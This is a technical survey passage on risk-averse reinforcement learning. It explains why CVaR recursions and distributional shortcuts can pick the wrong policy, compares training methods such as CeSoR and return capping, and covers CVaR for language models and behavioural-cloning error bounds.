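| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 1 | **0** | 40 | 40 |

The bold entries are the lowest values over all probabilities from 0 to 1, including those between the rows. The true CVaR of each action is the lowest value in its own column, and the best policy has the larger of these, which is 0. The recursion instead takes the larger value in each row and then takes the lowest of these. In effect, the agent can change its action in response to the adversary's reweighting. If the adversary puts all the probability on $s_1$, which is the worst case for the safe action, the agent switches to the risky action and gets a mean of 40, and if the adversary picks a probability of 0.4, the agent takes the safe action.

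No real agent can do this. It takes one action in $s_1$, and that action determines which runs make up the worst half. Writing $\theta_\pi(\zeta)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under the reweighting $\zeta$, what holds in general is only

$$\max_\pi \min_\zeta \theta_\pi(\zeta) \;\le\; \min_\zeta \max_\pi \theta_\pi(\zeta).$$

The left side is the best CVaR, and the right side is the value the recursion computes. Chow and colleagues treat the two as equal in the induction step of their optimality proof. The two sides are equal in the two-step gamble but not here, and whenever they differ, the recursion's value is too optimistic.

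A finer grid does not help, because 4 is the exact solution of the recursion with a continuous range of levels. Chow and colleagues proved that repeated sweeps converge, but the limit is wrong. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed because the decomposition works for evaluating a policy and fails only for choosing one.

### When the recursion picks the wrong action

At a risk level of 0.6 in $s_1$, the safe and risky actions both have a CVaR of 0, so a lucky tie-break could still give the right policy. A second example by Hau and colleagues removes that possibility. State $s_2$ now returns 200, and $s_1$ offers three actions:

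| Action in $s_1$ | Return | CVaR of the whole policy at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0 | 0 |
| moderate | −100 or 400, equally likely | 50 |
| bold | −600 (1/4) or 600 (3/4) | 0 |

The moderate action is best at a starting level of 0.5, but the recursion does not select it at any level. In $s_1$ alone, the safe action has the highest CVaR at levels below 0.5, and the bold action has the highest CVaR at levels above 0.5. The moderate action is best only when its outcomes are combined with the 200 from the other branch. At a starting level of 0.5, the recursion computes a CVaR of 100 but chooses the safe or the bold action, and the actual CVaR of either choice is 0.

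Hau and colleagues show that such an error can occur at any risk level strictly between 0 and 1. Raising the stakes of the bold action can make the loss arbitrarily large.

### Why VaR works and entropic value at risk does not

The same idea gives correct answers for VaR. Suppose an agent may write off up to a fraction $\alpha$ of its runs, and its score is the worst return among the rest. The highest such score is the VaR. Dividing the write-offs among the branches gives

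$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\zeta \min_s \mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}(G \mid s),$$

with $y_s$ as before. The choice of $\zeta$ is now a maximisation, like the choice of policy, so their order does not matter. The agent can then pick the best action in each state separately.

In the first counterexample at level 0.3, the agent can take the risky action and ignore the 40% of runs through $s_1$ that return −50. These are 20% of all runs, which is within the 30% allowed, and every other run returns at least 10. The risky action therefore has a VaR of at least 10, while the safe action has a VaR of 0. Li, Zhong and Brandeau had published a very similar recursion in 2022, and Hau and colleagues corrected some technical details. When there are several $\alpha$-quantiles, the formula gives the largest. To get the smallest, the fraction ignored must be strictly below $\alpha$.

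Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, is the best lower bound on CVaR that the entropic risk measure can provide:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) + \frac{\ln\alpha}{\beta}\Big\}.$$

EVaR is also a worst-case mean, but the adversary may choose any distribution whose KL divergence from the true one is at most $-\ln\alpha$. In 2022, Ni and Lai published a decomposition of EVaR that uses the same branch levels $\alpha\zeta_s/p_s$ as CVaR. Hau and colleagues prove that this decomposition fails even for evaluating a fixed policy. In their example, $\alpha$ is 0.75, there is only one action, and the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the starting state. Ni and Lai's formula gives 1/3, while the true EVaR is about 0.14.

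No branch level may exceed 1, so the adversary can give the bad state a probability of at most 2/3, which uses only about a fifth of the divergence that EVaR allows. A correct formula must let the adversary divide the allowed divergence freely between moving probability across branches and distorting returns within them. Hau and colleagues derive such a formula for evaluating a policy, but it is still a minimum over reweightings, so it fails for choosing a policy just as CVaR's formula does.

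Without discounting, this problem is easy to avoid for EVaR. EVaR is defined as a maximum over $\beta$, which can be swapped with the maximum over policies. One can therefore run the entropic recursion for many values of $\beta$ and keep the policy with the highest $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) + \ln\alpha/\beta$.

### The evaluation gap

The decomposition is exact for a fixed policy, yet the recursion misjudges the policy it returns. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain this by looking at policies whose action depends on the current risk level. They define the evaluation gap as the value the recursion assigns to such a policy minus the policy's true CVaR, and prove that the gap is never negative.

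In the example with three actions, the recursion can produce a policy that takes the bold action at levels above 0.5 and the safe action otherwise. If the level starts at 0.5, the recursion's worst case leaves it there, so the agent always takes the safe action in $s_1$ and every run has a return of 0 or 200. The policy's value in the recursion is 100, but its true CVaR is 0.

Godbout and Durand prove that the gap is zero exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point of every run so that three conditions hold for some true worst-case reweighting:

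- The level starts at $\alpha$, and at the end of each run it equals $\alpha$ times that run's weight.
- At every step, the possible next levels average to the current level.
- The policy, given the assigned level, prescribes the action that the agent actually took.

The true worst case doubles the weight of the runs through $s_1$, so their level must end at $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The safe action has only one outcome, so the level must already be 1 in $s_1$. But at level 1 the policy takes the bold action, which contradicts the last condition. The recursion therefore leaves out the true worst case.

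A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the last condition, so the decomposition is exact for it. Some policies that use the level also have no gap between their value and their true CVaR. One such policy takes the moderate action at levels of 0.5 and above and the safe action below 0.5. Its value and true CVaR are both 50, and no policy has a higher true CVaR. The recursion selects a different policy because that policy has an inflated value of 100.

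### One policy for every starting level

Repairing the recursion would not bring back its main attraction. Godbout and Durand prove that in this example no deterministic policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every starting level:

| Starting level $\alpha$ | Best action in $s_1$ | Best CVaR | Risk level in $s_1$ | Best starting budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | safe | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
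| 0.5 | moderate | 50 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | bold | 133 | 0.5 | 600 |

In all three cases the agent reaches $s_1$ at level 0.5, but it needs a different action each time. A level of 0.5 means that half the runs through $s_1$ are among the worst overall. The level does not specify how high a return must be to stay out of that group, which depends on the other branch.

The budget supplies this missing cut-off. The agent receives no rewards before $s_1$, so it arrives there with its starting budget unchanged. The action with the smallest expected shortfall is the safe one for a budget of 0, the moderate one for 200, and the bold one for 600.

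Muni and colleagues point out that one table of budgets works for every risk level. Godbout and Durand therefore understate what budget methods can do when they describe them as limited to one starting level and advise practitioners to train a policy for the level they need. Muni and colleagues' point does not contradict the impossibility proof, which concerns policies whose only inputs are the state and the risk level.

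Godbout and Durand still see a practical advantage in risk levels, because the range from 0 to 1 doesn't have to be adjusted for each task. The range of useful budgets is also bounded, but it depends on the task. It remains an open question whether, for one given starting level, every history-dependent policy has a risk-level version without a gap.

### Algorithms that inherited the flaw

Hau and colleagues name several later works that rely on the faulty recursion for CVaR:

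- Stanko and Macek's faster version from 2019, which they combined with distributional reinforcement learning
- a 2019 method by Chapman and colleagues for keeping a system within safe states
- a 2019 motion planner for automated vehicles by Jin and colleagues
- a 2021 method by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes for agents that are unsure of the transition probabilities, which, as *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) notes, adopts Chow and colleagues' view of the problem as a game
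- papers from 2022 and 2023 by Ding and Feinberg, who make the same exchange of maximum and minimum implicitly

A policy from one of these algorithms may still be good, and a policy from Chow and colleagues' algorithm can be checked. The algorithm's converged value is never below the best achievable CVaR, even on a coarse grid, because interpolating between levels can only raise it. Running the policy many times in an accurate simulator gives an estimate of its actual CVaR. Apart from sampling error, the policy falls short of the best achievable CVaR by at most the difference between the converged value and this estimate, so it is optimal if the two agree. In the example with three actions, the difference at level 0.5 is 100 and the actual shortfall is 50.

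## Training risk-averse policies from sampled trajectories

Small tasks can be solved exactly with a table of states and remaining budgets, but tasks with camera images or millions of possible states need a neural network that learns from sampled runs. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the policy gradient as the most popular training method for CVaR. This method runs the current policy many times, then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ slightly to make actions from good runs more likely and actions from bad runs less likely.

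### The CVaR gradient

For expected return, the direction of the adjustment is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[(G-m)\sum_h \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

Moving the parameters in the direction of the sum makes the run's actions more likely. The return minus a baseline $m$ sets how far to move. Any constant works as the baseline because the sum averages to zero over all runs.

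The formula for CVaR follows from writing it as $\max_b\{b-\mathbb{E}[(b-G)_+]/\alpha\}$, where the best budget $b$ is the VaR, here called $v$. A small change in $\theta$ also moves the VaR. But at a maximum, a small change in $b$ makes no difference to first order, so only the changed probabilities of the runs matter:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[G\le v]\,(G-v)\sum_h \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

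Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived this formula in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* by tracking how the edge of the tail moves as $\theta$ changes. They assumed that the return has a continuous distribution.

To estimate the gradient from $N$ trajectories, one takes the $\alpha N$-th lowest return as the estimate of $v$ and averages over the trajectories with returns at or below it. With 400 trajectories and $\alpha = 0.05$, the update uses the worst 20. The best of those 20 has weight zero because its return is the estimated quantile, so at most 19 trajectories affect the policy. If the quantile is −10, a trajectory with a return of −50 has weight −40 and one with a return of −11 has weight −1.

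Because its weights are never positive, the CVaR gradient only discourages the actions in bad runs. Good behaviour becomes more likely only because the alternatives become less likely.

Unlike in the risk-neutral case, the baseline has to be the quantile. If a programmer applies the ordinary gradient to the worst 20 runs with no baseline, in a task where every return is positive, then every weight is positive and the update makes the actions in those runs more likely. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from leaving out the quantile can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting the quantile still leaves some bias because the quantile is estimated, but this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. They also prove that repeated updates converge to a local optimum.

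A local optimum may be a poor one, as the two-step gamble shows. Step one pays 0 or 2, and the agent then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. Let $q_0$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of gambling after a first reward of 0 and of 2. At level 0.5, the CVaR is

$$1 + \tfrac12\,(q_0-q_2)_+ .$$

A policy that cannot condition on the first reward has $q_0 = q_2$, so its CVaR stays at 1 however long it is trained. A policy that can condition on it will reach the best value, 1.5, if it starts with $q_0 > q_2$, but if it starts with $q_2 > q_0$, the gradient is zero and only sampling noise can change the policy. Muni and colleagues point out that most CVaR policy-gradient methods nevertheless search only Markovian policies.

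### Wasted samples and blindness to success

Discarding 95% of the runs makes the gradient noisy, so CVaR improves slowly and unevenly during training. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction $\alpha$ would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at $\alpha = 0.05$.

A flat curve suggests a different problem, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. Their example is the Guarded Maze, an 8-by-8 maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of runs. When present, the guard deducts a highly variable number of points, averaging 32. The guard's expected deduction across all runs is 6.4 points, less than the penalty for the long path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher mean return.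 But in the worst 5% of runs on the short path, the guard deducts about 76 points on average, so the long path is best at $\alpha = 0.05$.

At the start of training, about 70% of runs reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and by about the 15th update the long path's share rose to as much as 50%. But no long-path run was ever among the worst 5%, so none was used in an update. After about ten updates, the worst runs in most batches all avoided the guard but never reached the target. Each returned exactly −32, so the quantile was also −32, which made every weight, and therefore the gradient, zero.

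A larger batch does not help. Suppose the worst fraction $\beta$ of a policy's runs all have the same return, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $N = 400$, the probability of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Raising $N$ lowers this bound, because a larger batch estimates the quantile more reliably. In the maze, $\beta$ reached about 0.9.

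A practitioner can distinguish noisy updates from stalled training by logging how many runs have a nonzero weight. If the number stays near $\alpha N$, the updates are merely noisy. If it drops to zero while the batch still contains good runs, training has stalled, though the parameters may keep drifting for a while because optimisers such as Adam carry momentum over from earlier updates.

### Harder conditions and a gradually tightened risk level

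Greenberg and colleagues address both problems with an algorithm called CeSoR. It starts with $\alpha' = 1$, which uses every run, and lowers $\alpha'$ linearly to the target over the first 80% of training. Halfway through the 250 training updates in the maze, $\alpha'$ is still about 0.41, so the early updates include successful runs.

On its own, this schedule led the agent to the short path, which is better for a risk-neutral agent. By the time $\alpha'$ was low enough to penalise the short path, the agent no longer tried the long one. CeSoR therefore also makes the training conditions harsher. It learns which simulator settings lead to bad returns, here a more frequent guard or a larger guard penalty, and samples them more often. To correct for this, each run's weight includes the ratio of its conditions' true probability to their probability in training. A fifth of the maze runs still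 use the original conditions, which keeps the quantile estimate accurate. With harsher conditions alone, the agent overlooked the long path. It learned to take that path only when the harsher conditions were combined with the schedule.

The other two benchmarks used $\alpha = 0.01$, so only 4 runs in a batch of 400 fall in the tail. In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds, and the car brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of its 20 decisions. CeSoR kept a longer distance from the car and reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than risk-neutral training, even when measured by CVaR.

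In the last benchmark, the agent rents servers to handle user requests, and a sudden peak in demand occurs about once in 72 one-hour runs. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned to rent eight servers at all times. The agent trained with CeSoR rented five by default and added more during peaks. Its CVaR cost was 17% lower than with the standard gradient and 44% lower than with risk-neutral training, while its average cost was only 7% higher than with risk-neutral training.

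These gains were measured against a weak baseline, the standard gradient. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that this gradient credits every action in a run with the whole return, including rewards that came before it, and uses no learned estimate of how good each state is. CeSoR also requires control over the training conditions. That is easy in a simulator, but an investor with one recorded market history cannot generate more examples of crashes.

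### Capping the return

Mead and colleagues use every run and need no control over the environment. They choose a cap $C$ and maximise the average of $\min(G, C)$. If $C$ is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises this average also has the best CVaR.

The cap $C$ plays the same role as the budget. Since $\min(G,C) = C-(C-G)_+$, maximising the expected capped return is the same as minimising the expected shortfall below $C$. To give feedback at every step, Mead and colleagues reward the agent for each increase in its capped running total. Without discounting, this is the same signal that Muni and colleagues analysed, which rewards each reduction in the remaining shortfall. The policy also takes the running total as input, so it has the memory that static CVaR requires.

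The right cap is unknown at first, so after each update the algorithm moves $C$ part of the way towards the current policy's VaR, while keeping $C$ at or above a chosen minimum. Mead and colleagues show that any policy's CVaR is a valid minimum, because it cannot exceed the right cap.

A valid minimum can still lead to a poor result. In the two-step gamble at level 0.5, always choosing the safe option gives a CVaR of 1. With a cap of 1, the best response to a first reward of 0 is the safe option. The resulting policy has a VaR of 1, so the cap stays at 1 and the agent never reaches the CVaR of 1.5 that a cap of 3 would give.

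The experiments used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. To get a stronger baseline than the standard gradient, Mead and colleagues also built CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO only to the worst runs.

| Environment | $\alpha$ | Return capping | CVaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game: six bets, each won with probability 0.8 | 0.2 | Highest CVaR | Lower CVaR |
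| Driving across a road network with random delays | 0.05 | Learned to reach the goal | Similar, but 2 of 8 training runs never learned to reach the goal |
| Guarded Maze, continuous positions | 0.05 | Long path in 6 of 6 training runs | Long path in 2 of 6, short path in 1, goal not reached in 3 |
| Guarded Maze, grid | 0.2 | Long path | Long path, after about twice as many steps |
| Lunar Lander, with a large random bonus for landing on the right | 0.2 | Landed safely on the left | Landed on the left, but stayed too cautious to improve |

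Agents trained with the standard CVaR gradient barely learned to bet in the betting game and never reached the goal in the continuous maze. That maze was harder than the original because Mead and colleagues removed the limit of 32 on the step penalty. The limit had reduced the penalty for wandering without reaching the goal.

Results depended heavily on the minimum cap. The theoretically correct value worked best in the betting game and on the road network but worst in both mazes, where the agent settled on the short path. A low cap worked better in the mazes because the agent initially lost nothing by taking extra steps, so it kept exploring until it found the long path. In Lunar Lander, a minimum based on doing nothing did not work reliably, so Mead and colleagues used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train. Since a low cap helps in the maze but traps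 the agent in the gamble, the safest approach is to try several caps and keep the policy with the best measured CVaR.

Mead and colleagues did not test CeSoR, so the experiments do not settle which remedy is better where both are possible.

### Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step

Distributional reinforcement learning seems to offer an easier route. A network learns to predict the whole distribution of future return for each state and action, usually as a list of quantiles. A standard agent picks the action with the highest mean. Dabney and colleagues (2018) and Keramati and colleagues (2020), among others, made the agent risk-averse by having it pick the action whose predicted distribution has the highest CVaR, a change that takes only a few lines of code.

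Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this shortcut optimises neither static CVaR nor nested CVaR, which reapplies the measure at every step. Their proof uses small tasks. Its conditions are met, for example, when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and two independent accidents each have a probability of 0.3.

In one task, the agent chooses at the start between a guaranteed 0.1 and an option that pays 0 if two accidents happen in succession and 1 otherwise. The option pays 0 in only 9% of runs, so its CVaR over the worst fifth of runs is 0.55, and the shortcut selects it. Nested CVaR values the option at 0, because each accident alone is likely enough to fill the worst fifth of outcomes at its step. The shortcut therefore misses the nested optimum, which is the guaranteed 0.1.

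In another task, the agent makes its choice only after the first accident. The 70% of runs without that accident end with a return of 1. In the rest, the agent can take a certain 0.1 or risk the second accident, receiving 0 if it happens and 1 if it does not. The risky option has a CVaR of 0 when calculated from that point, so the shortcut leads the agent to take the 0.1. Over all runs, this gives a CVaR of 0.1, while taking the risk would give 0.55. The best policy here always takes the same action in the same state, so the shortcut can fail even when no memory is needed.

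The loss can be large. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that chooses twice between a certain −5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. At level 0.1, the gamble alone has a CVaR of −10, so an agent trained with the shortcut takes the −5 at the last step. It then prefers the −5 at the first step too, so every run returns −10. Gambling both times gives a negative return in only 1% of runs and has a CVaR of 79.

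### Two repairs

Lim and Malik's fix replaces the CVaR of the future return with the expected shortfall below a moving threshold. The threshold is again the remaining budget, which starts at the $\alpha$-quantile of the return predicted for the best first action. To keep the network simple, they store only one return distribution for each state and action, regardless of the threshold. A single distribution cannot represent the best behaviour later in the run if that behaviour depends on the threshold.

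Their theory therefore covers only tasks in which some optimal policy needs no memory, a restriction that *Beyond CVaR* (2025) also notes. Under a further condition, the update leaves the return distribution of such a policy unchanged, so that distribution is a fixed point. Lim and Malik leave open whether training converges to it, and there can be more than one fixed point. In the two-step gamble, starting thresholds of 1 and 3 each lead back to the same threshold, but only 3 gives the best CVaR.

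In Lim and Malik's tests, the repair did better than the shortcut. One task has three steps, each with a choice between a noisy reward that averages 1 and a steadier one that averages 0.8. Noise partly cancels over three steps, so the noisy reward is the better choice at levels above roughly 0.6. The shortcut ignores earlier rewards, so at the last step it chooses the noisy reward only above roughly 0.8. Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using prices simulated from 2005–2015 data for ten large companies. On real prices from 2016 to 2019, the repaired agents had a higher CVaR than the shortcut's, especially at low $\alpha$. In the Atari game Asterix, the shortcut had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than a risk-neutral agent, while the repaired agent had the best CVaR overall. Each comparison used only three random seeds per setting. The method may compare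 less well with policy gradients. Mead and colleagues cite 2024 results by Luo and colleagues in which it performed poorly.

Zhou and colleagues propose Trajectory Q-Learning, which uses the full sequence of states and actions so far to predict the return of the whole run, including past rewards. The agent picks the action whose predicted return scores best under CVaR or any other measure that reweights the quantiles of the return. Zhou and colleagues prove that no round of improvement makes the policy worse. In a grid world with safe rewards of 20 and risky rewards of 100, their method found the best route. Lim and Malik's method found a route slightly better than the shortcut, whose returns were always negative.

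The guarantee depends on two restrictions. Zhou and colleagues assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state, so all the randomness is in the rewards, and the history leaves the rewards out. A fixed sequence of actions therefore always produces the same history, and the agent is in effect choosing the best such sequence. In the two-step gamble, the history is the same whether the first reward is 0 or 2, so the method can do no better than a CVaR of 1. Adding the rewards to the history would not fix this, just as recording the first reward in the state did not fix the recursion with CVaR.

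### Other ways to weight the return distribution

CVaR is one of many *distortion* risk measures, which reweight the quantiles of the return. Each is defined by a function $h$ that rises from 0 to 1, and its value is $\int x\,dh(F(x))$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the return. Its policy gradient has the same form as the others, with a weight of $-\int_G^{\infty} h'(F(x))\,dx$ on a run with return $G$. For CVaR, $h'$ is $1/\alpha$ in the worst fraction $\alpha$ and 0 above it, which gives the weight $(G-v)/\alpha$ again. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz et al., 2022) trains policies directly on objectives defined through the cumulative distribution. *Beyond CVaR* optimises spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. Cumulative prospect theory (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which describes how people choose between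 gambles, applies separate distortions to gains and losses and counts a loss more heavily than an equal gain. It overweights small probabilities of extreme outcomes, good or bad, so it is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking throughout. The gradient formula still works when applied to gains and losses separately. As with CVaR, the best policy under these objectives may depend on the rewards collected so far.

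### Language models

A language model chooses each word with the whole text so far as its input, so its policy already depends on the history and doesn't need a separately designed memory. However, the text may not show the rewards, so the model may have to infer how well the run is going. The text also contains only one run, while the right amount of caution depends on the other runs, as it did in the two-step gamble, so someone has to set the target. Training at a fixed $\alpha$ builds the target into the network's weights. To let users choose their own risk level, the prompt has to include the target.

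CVaR is a poor choice when the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, its CVaR is

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\Big).$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR of a pass/fail reward is zero for a model that fails 30% of the time and for one that fails 10% of the time, so training that starts from either would get no signal from successes. Once failures drop below 5%, CVaR rises with the success rate $p$ and ranks models in the same order. CVaR therefore adds information beyond the success rate only when the reward has degrees, as when it measures the severity of a harmful answer.

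Fine-tuning often infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of outputs instead of using a numerical reward. According to *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, published in September 2026, earlier work combined such comparisons with static or nested CVaR and quantile objectives, but assumed that nobody had tampered with the answers. In this paper's setting, a person compares the run from each of $K$ episodes with a fixed reference run, and an adversary may reverse up to $C$ of the answers.

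The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and estimates the weights. It gives less influence to comparisons with unfamiliar features, because a reversed answer does the most damage where there is little other data. It sets each comparison's influence before seeing the answer. It then plans with the remaining budget as part of the state. Because it never observes the true rewards, it updates the budget with its own estimates, so errors in those estimates also make the budget that the policy relies on inaccurate.

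With known transition probabilities, the total regret grows no faster than

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $\kappa$ measures how strongly the answers respond to differences in reward. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second, which comes from the reversed answers, by 20. A risk-averse learner is more vulnerable to tampering because CVaR can give a single bad run up to $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the algorithm had consistently lower regret than a version that treated all comparisons equally. The theory covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, so it does not show how much a fine-tuned language model would suffer from the same attacks.

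Some objectives for language models score a set of answers rather than one. Pass@k, a common measure for mathematics and programming, is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if each is independently correct with probability $p$. More generally, the expected best return of $k$ independent runs is a distortion measure with $h(u)=u^k$, because all $k$ returns fall below $x$ with probability $F(x)^k$. This measure favours risk, while the expected worst return, which has $h(u)=1-(1-u)^k$, is risk-averse.

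These objectives change which prompts matter in training. With $k = 8$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by about 3.8 times as much when $p$ is 0.1, and by almost nothing when $p$ is 0.9, so the updates concentrate on hard prompts. When answers are either right or wrong, the worst-of-$k$ objective equals $p^k$. Its gradient can be very small but is never exactly zero while $p$ is above 0, whereas the gradient of CVaR can be. A score for the variety of a set of answers differs from both because it depends on how the answers compare with each other, not only on their separate returns.

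### What each method optimises

| Method | What it optimises | What the policy remembers |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient, Tamar and colleagues | Static CVaR, up to a local optimum | Nothing, unless the designer adds it to the state |
| CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues | Static CVaR, after a phase with milder risk levels | Nothing |
| Return capping, Mead and colleagues | Expected shortfall below a cap, which gives the best static CVaR if the cap is right | The running total of rewards |
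| Best CVaR of the future return at each step | Neither static nor nested CVaR | Nothing |
| Moving threshold, Lim and Malik | Static CVaR, if some optimal policy needs no memory; convergence unproven | The remaining budget, although the learned distributions ignore it |
| Trajectory Q-Learning, Zhou and colleagues | Any distortion measure of the total return, if transitions are certain and the policy ignores past rewards | Past states and actions |
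| CVaR from corrupted comparisons, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* | Static CVaR of a reward inferred from human answers | The remaining budget, based on estimated rewards |

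## Choosing what an imitator should match

Training an imitator requires first deciding what counts as a good copy of the expert. The table lists four targets, from weakest to strongest. In the last column, the expert is Y, which chooses its first action by coin flip and then repeats it, and the learner is X, which flips again at the second step.

| Target | What an exact match guarantees | Can a Markovian policy always match it? | Does X match Y? |
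|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | The same mean return under one reward | Yes | Yes |
| Occupancy measure at each step | The same mean return under every per-step reward | Yes | Yes |
| Return distribution | The same mean, VaR and CVaR under one reward | No | No |
| Trajectory distribution | The same result under any score of runs | No | No |

The middle two are not strictly ordered, since two policies in the coin example could match on either one and differ on the other. For some rewards, matching the return distribution requires matching the trajectory distribution. If $a$ earned 2 at the first step and 1 at the second, the four possible runs would return 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the return would identify the run.

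### What occupancy matching secures

Suppose the expert's reward is unknown but lies between 0 and 1 at each step. The largest possible difference in expected return between the expert $E$ and a learner $\pi$ is

$$\max_{0\le r\le 1}\big|J_r(E)-J_r(\pi)\big| \;=\; \sum_h \tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\big|d^E_h(s,a)-d^\pi_h(s,a)\big|.$$

The worst reward pays 1 for every pair that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and 0 for the rest. Close occupancies therefore guarantee close expected returns, whatever the reward. Lazzati and Metelli give this as one reason why most imitation algorithms match occupancy. The other is that a Markovian policy is enough. It copies the expert's average behaviour in each state:

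$$\pi_h(a\mid s) = \frac{d^E_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d^E_h(s,a')}.$$

Both policies start from the same state distribution. If their state distributions match at step $h$, then by this formula their action frequencies match too, and because they act in the same environment, their state distributions also match at step $h+1$.

With Y as the expert, the formula gives X. Two Markovian policies tie for the return distribution closest to Y's. One of them plays $a$ with probability 0.71 at both steps and has a mean return of 1.41, while Y's is 1. A learner without memory therefore has to choose between matching the expert's mean and matching its return distribution as closely as possible.

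### Behavioural cloning as a trajectory-level method

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. With the logarithmic loss, it minimises a divergence between distributions over whole trajectories, even though the policy predicts one action at a time.

The probability that a Markovian policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$ is

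$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}p(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

The expert's trajectory probability has the same factors for the environment. They cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim E}\Big[\sum_{h}\ln\frac{\pi_E(a_h\mid \tau_h)}{\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)}\Big],$$

where $\tau_h$ is everything up to and including state $s_h$. The learner affects only the denominators, so minimising the divergence means minimising the average of $-\sum_h\ln\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)$ over the expert's runs. That is behavioural cloning, and it requires no knowledge of the dynamics. The runs come from the expert, so changing the learner does not change which states count.

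If the expert has memory and the learner does not, the best the learner can do is to predict the expert's average action in each state at each step. This is the occupancy-matching policy again. The divergence that remains is

$$\sum_h I\big(a_h;\ \text{past}\mid s_h\big),$$

where $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the past helps to predict the expert's action once the state is known. For Y copied by X it is $\ln 2$, because the first action fully determines the second. A practitioner can estimate it by training two models on the expert's data, one that sees the history and one that sees only the state and step number, and comparing their log losses on held-out runs. A large difference means that the Markovian model is losing something.

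### Does the error grow with the length of the run?

Behavioural cloning has a reputation for compounding errors, because one mistake can take the learner into states that the expert never visited, where it has no data. In the older analysis, a learner that errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's steps may lose up to about $\varepsilon H^2$ in total reward over an episode of $H$ steps, if the reward per step is at most 1.

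Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained a better bound by comparing whole trajectories. They use the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2,$$

which runs from 0 to 2 and, unlike KL, stays finite when the learner gives some expert run probability zero. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class of policies $\Pi$ that contains the expert. Standard results on maximum likelihood then say that, with $n$ expert runs and probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. If the expert is also deterministic and the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's shortfall in expected return is at most

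$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $H$ does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 2,800 runs guarantee a shortfall below 0.05, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions and are in the same state, so this probability is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions. The older argument counted errors in the states the expert visits, then needed an extra factor of $H$ to bound the errors in the states the learner visits.

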